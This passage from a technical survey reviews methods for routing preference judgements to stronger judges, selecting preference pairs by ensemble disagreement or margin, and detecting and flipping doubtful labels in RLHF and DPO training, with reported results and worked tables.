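Xu and colleagues also used the router to train a language model. The language model wrote four responses to each of 19,456 prompts, and the training reward for a response was its average margin over the other three. A verdict from DeepSeek-R1 counted as a margin of 2, 0 or −2.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, the trained models' win rates against a fixed opponent were 28.9, 28.9 and 29.8 per cent when the judge decided 6.6, 9.0 and 18.3 per cent of the pairs. Random routing with similar numbers of judge calls gave win rates of 26.5, 27.7 and 28.5 per cent.

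These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in each win rate, roughly two points either way. Two of the three models trained with random routing also did worse than the model trained without any judge, which had a win rate of 28.1 per cent. Since DeepSeek-R1 is the more accurate judge, this probably reflects chance differences between training runs. The benchmark results are therefore much stronger evidence for the router than the training results.

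### Routing by an ensemble's votes

Singhal and colleagues (November 2026) use an ensemble's disagreement for routing. Each member votes for the best of 20 responses, and the router queries the oracle, the expensive source of labels, when the votes scatter widely. It measures scatter by the entropy of the votes, −Σ q log q, where q is the share of votes for each response. With ten members, the entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.69 for an even split between two responses, and 2.30 for ten different choices. Prompt offsets and differences in scale don't affect this measure. But votes can also scatter among responses of nearly equal quality, which is one reason to filter out toss-ups afterwards.

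The threshold adapts to each batch of prompts. The router tries every way of splitting the batch into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group and takes the one that maximises

w₀ × w₁ × (m₀ − m₁)²,

where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the batch and m₀ and m₁ are their average entropies. The high-entropy group goes to the oracle. This avoids having to choose a threshold by hand, but it depends only on how the prompts in a batch compare with one another. If an ensemble were reliable on every prompt in a batch, the router could still send some of them to the oracle.

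Singhal and colleagues trained the language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on preference pairs. Over 500 rounds, their method used 27,300 oracle labels for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while ordinary DPO on fresh responses used 64,000. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, their method used 31,500 labels and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, while the strongest earlier method used 45,300 labels and reached 14.2 per cent. The two methods' win rates for the Llama model, 11.7 and 11.5 per cent, were too close to separate.

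To isolate the effect of disagreement, a control experiment replaced the vote-based decision with a random one that sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle. Routing by votes gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels and did better overall in each of three paired runs. If the two rules were equally good, routing by votes would still do better in all three runs one time in eight.

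They also tried a confidence check, which sent a prompt to the oracle if the ensemble's confidence was too low even for its highest-confidence pair. This raised the number of labels to about 38,000 and made the results slightly worse. This result suggests that low confidence adds little once a system routes by disagreement, but a direct test would compare the two signals at the same number of labels.

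The oracle in these experiments was itself a reward model, and it also determined the win rates in the comparison with random routing. Its labels are always consistent, but people often disagree, so a human label would give the ensemble less information than the oracle's label on prompts that divide people.

### When a small margin is a poor guide

Accuracy counts every wrong choice equally, although some do far more harm than others. The expected gain from consulting a better source is the chance that the current choice is wrong multiplied by the average loss when it is wrong. An uncertainty measure could predict either factor.

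Landesberg (March 2026) tested routing with this gain as the target. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 500 prompts, and the router could obtain the reference labels for a quarter of the prompts. On those it chose the best response, and on the rest it kept GPT-5's choice:

| How the router picks prompts | Average quality of chosen responses | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
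| Smallest margin between the top two scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Largest true gain | 0.836 | 100% |

For the third rule, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to give a 95 per cent interval with each score. The intervals were badly calibrated, containing the true value only 74 per cent of the time, but their widths were still useful for ranking prompts. Width correlated at 0.26 with the gain, compared with 0.01 for the margin. It mainly predicted how much worse a wrong choice would be (0.34), and hardly predicted whether the choice was wrong (0.08).

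The margin failed largely because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. The top two responses tied on 99 per cent of the prompts, leaving a margin of zero. A reward model with continuous scores rarely produces ties, so its margins could be much more useful.

Routing by margin had problems besides ties. On the full set of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 was right slightly more often when the margin was large, but its mistakes there were worse. These two effects roughly cancelled, so routing by margin was hardly better than routing at random. Some large margins came from prompts on which every response was mediocre.

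Landesberg also had GPT-5 score each response five times and used the standard deviation of the scores as the measure of uncertainty. This spread also had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain, and routing by it worked about as well as routing by the stated interval. When Landesberg grouped the prompts by spread, the groups with more spread had slightly fewer wrong choices, but those wrong choices were much worse. Testing only whether spread predicts errors would have missed its value for routing.

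Averaging the five scores also reduced ties for the top score from 99 to 29 per cent of prompts and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Rescoring only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0 per cent correct choices with an average of 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

Repeated scores from one model show how much its judgement varies between attempts, but an error it makes on every attempt doesn't show up as variation. An ensemble of separately trained models could reveal some of those errors. Landesberg suggests combining different judges, but tested only repeated scores from the same judge.

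Routing by interval width still captured 25 per cent of the possible gain on 150 held-out prompts. The signal was weaker elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.13 on mathematics problems and 0.10 in a further test on 300 prompts.

### Agreement across prompts, errors within them

An invented example with two prompts shows how a judge can agree well with the reference labels overall and still choose badly:

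| | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2, response B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.95 because the judge gives much higher scores to the responses to the first prompt, which are much better than those to the second. But the judge picks the worse response on both prompts.

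In Landesberg's main dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the reference labels and 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Including a deliberately unhelpful response raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other responses apart. Recalibration can also make a judge look better without helping it choose responses. Across five judges, isotonic regression improved the overall correlation by about 23 per cent but barely changed the share of the possible best-of-four gain that they achieved (−0.3 points).

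One remedy is to ask for direct comparisons, but the results are mixed. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 achieved 61.2 per cent of the possible gain when it compared the two responses directly and 21.1 per cent when it scored them separately. But in a smaller test with four responses per prompt, separate scoring achieved 79.8 per cent, while comparing all six pairs achieved 68.6 per cent. The best format for a router's judge may therefore depend on how many responses it has to rank.

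### Choosing pairs to label

A new label can correct a wrong choice and still do little to improve the reward model on other pairs.

In an early example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games using comparisons of short clips of behaviour. The researchers sampled many pairs of clips, had each member of an ensemble predict the preferred clip, and asked for labels on the pairs where the predictions varied most. They called this selection rule a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. The overall approach became a foundation of RLHF, but its success is not evidence for the rule.

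*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a simple version of the rule. If a share p of the ensemble members prefer the first option, the disagreement is p(1 − p). Five members can give only three values: 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.16 for 4 to 1 and 0.24 for 3 to 2. The value doesn't depend on how strongly each member prefers its choice, so five members with very weak preferences can get the same score as five with strong but conflicting ones.

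Results from 2026 are mixed. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives from preferences, compares random selection with a rule that takes the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. In simulated control, the uncertainty rule brought a modest gain, but clip length mattered much more than clip selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule for DPO with modern language models, based on the language model's uncertainty and the reward margin, and finds that random selection is hard to beat at the same labelling budget. Neither rule uses ensemble disagreement, but Gleave and Irving's rule did, and it failed to beat random selection.

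One explanation for such failures is that uncertainty about a margin matters only if it leaves the preferred response in doubt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a selection rule on this idea. For each pair they compute a confidence interval for the true margin and select the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated margin.

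The value is positive only if the interval includes zero. Three invented pairs show how this differs from simpler rules:

| Pair | Estimated margin | Half-width | Half-width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule that uses only uncertainty selects pair 1, although its preferred response is already clear. A rule that uses only the margin selects pair 3, a near-tie about which the model already has little uncertainty. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair 2, where a label is more likely to settle the preference.

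They prove that the difference can be large. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small margin ε and the rest with a margin of 1. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, their rule needs about d + 1/ε² labels to get every preference right, while a rule based on uncertainty alone needs about d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 200 and 10,000.

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Over 50 runs, it gave higher pair accuracy than random selection and four other rules. A rule based on uncertainty alone did well early but then stopped improving, while one that picked the smallest margins started slowly and caught up later. When the resulting reward models were used to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, two larger reward models also rated the choices made with Zhao and Jun's rule higher,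 although some differences were within the margin of error.

Zhao and Jun kept the language model's internal features fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, which makes the confidence intervals easy to compute. The spread of an ensemble's margins could provide a similar interval width, but it would miss errors that all the ensemble's members share. Zhao and Jun's result might not hold when training also changes the features.

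Getting every preference right would also require many labels. At a true margin of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split by two standard errors would take about 1,600 labels for that pair alone, and choosing the wrong response would do little harm. Singhal and colleagues therefore exclude pairs for which the members' probabilities are mostly close to 0.5. If the members all agree, this excludes pairs with probabilities between roughly 0.29 and 0.71. Removing this filter made their results only slightly worse.

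### A small test of selecting prompts by disagreement

In a pilot experiment, Afrin and Shihab used disagreement among reward models to choose training data for DPO. They trained two copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 for three rounds, one on the prompts where several reward models disagreed most and the other on the same number of randomly drawn prompts. A held-out reward model then scored both copies' responses to 120 prompts.

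Selecting by disagreement gave higher scores in all three pairs of training runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain is 0.023, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain three times the average.

Afrin and Shihab also used an exact test, which calculates how often random signs on the three differences would give a result at least this extreme. The two-sided p-value is 0.25, the smallest possible with three differences, so no result from this design could have been significant on this test. Using 120 prompts doesn't remove this limit, because responses from the same trained model are not independent evidence about the training method. If the variation between runs is typical, about eight pairs of runs would probably be enough to detect a gain of 0.023.

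More runs would still leave the cause unclear, because prompts with high disagreement may have longer or worse responses, or lead to larger training updates. Afrin and Shihab planned separate controls for length, initial score and update size but did not run them. The held-out reward model may also share errors with the ones that selected the data.

The design is a weak test of labelling in particular, for two reasons. The ensemble's own mean supplied the labels for both copies, so disagreement never brought in new information from a better source. The selection rule also averaged response-level disagreement over each prompt's responses. Differing prompt offsets inflate this average, so the rule may have selected some prompts for reasons unrelated to their responses.

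### Finding and flipping doubtful labels

An ensemble can also check existing labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human preference data, each with the data in a different order. For every labelled pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score under each model, then computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. A negative mean indicates that the ensemble scored the rejected response higher on average, contradicting the label.

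The mean margin was negative for about 25 per cent of the training pairs, even though the reward models were trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues checked the method on separate pairs, which they sorted by mean margin and relabelled with GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4 per cent of those with means near zero, and 95.6 per cent of the 500 with the highest.

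They then divided the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation pairs, and those trained on the next two were about 50 per cent accurate. The remaining models did much better, although the highest tenth did not produce the best one.

Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths improved the reward models trained on them. This follows almost directly from the previous result, because reversing every label in a set also reverses the margins a reward model learns from it. A model that would have been right on 40 per cent of pairs should therefore be right on about 60 per cent.

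The more practical test used the whole dataset, with doubtful labels flipped or softened. The ordinary reward model scored higher on the original validation labels than the models trained on the changed labels, but those validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the original training labels. On pairs relabelled by GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label, the models trained on the changed labels were more stable and did better overall.

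Wang and colleagues also trained language models against these reward models with PPO, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. The drift grew steadily with the corrected labels, but with the original labels it rose sharply and fluctuated late in training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting responses to harmful prompts clearly better, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

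Although the method uses an ensemble, it identifies doubtful labels by the mean margin and not by disagreement. Three of their examples show why:

| Prompt | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | Label probably wrong |
| How to set up a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | Nearly a tie |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | Label clearly right |

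The reward models disagree most about the clearest label and least about the near-tie. Across the dataset, the standard deviation is also highest at both ends of the range of mean margins. Flipping the labels with the most disagreement would therefore reverse many of the best ones. The ensemble helps here by making the mean less noisy, and a single reward model's margins might identify many of the same labels.

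A mean far below zero also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The ten reward models could share a bias towards longer answers and give a short answer the lower score even when the labeller was right to choose it, and GPT-4 could have the same bias. Where people's preferences differ, flipping a label replaces one person's preference with the majority's. Softening the label instead, so that training aims for a probability below 1, keeps some of that person's preference in the data.
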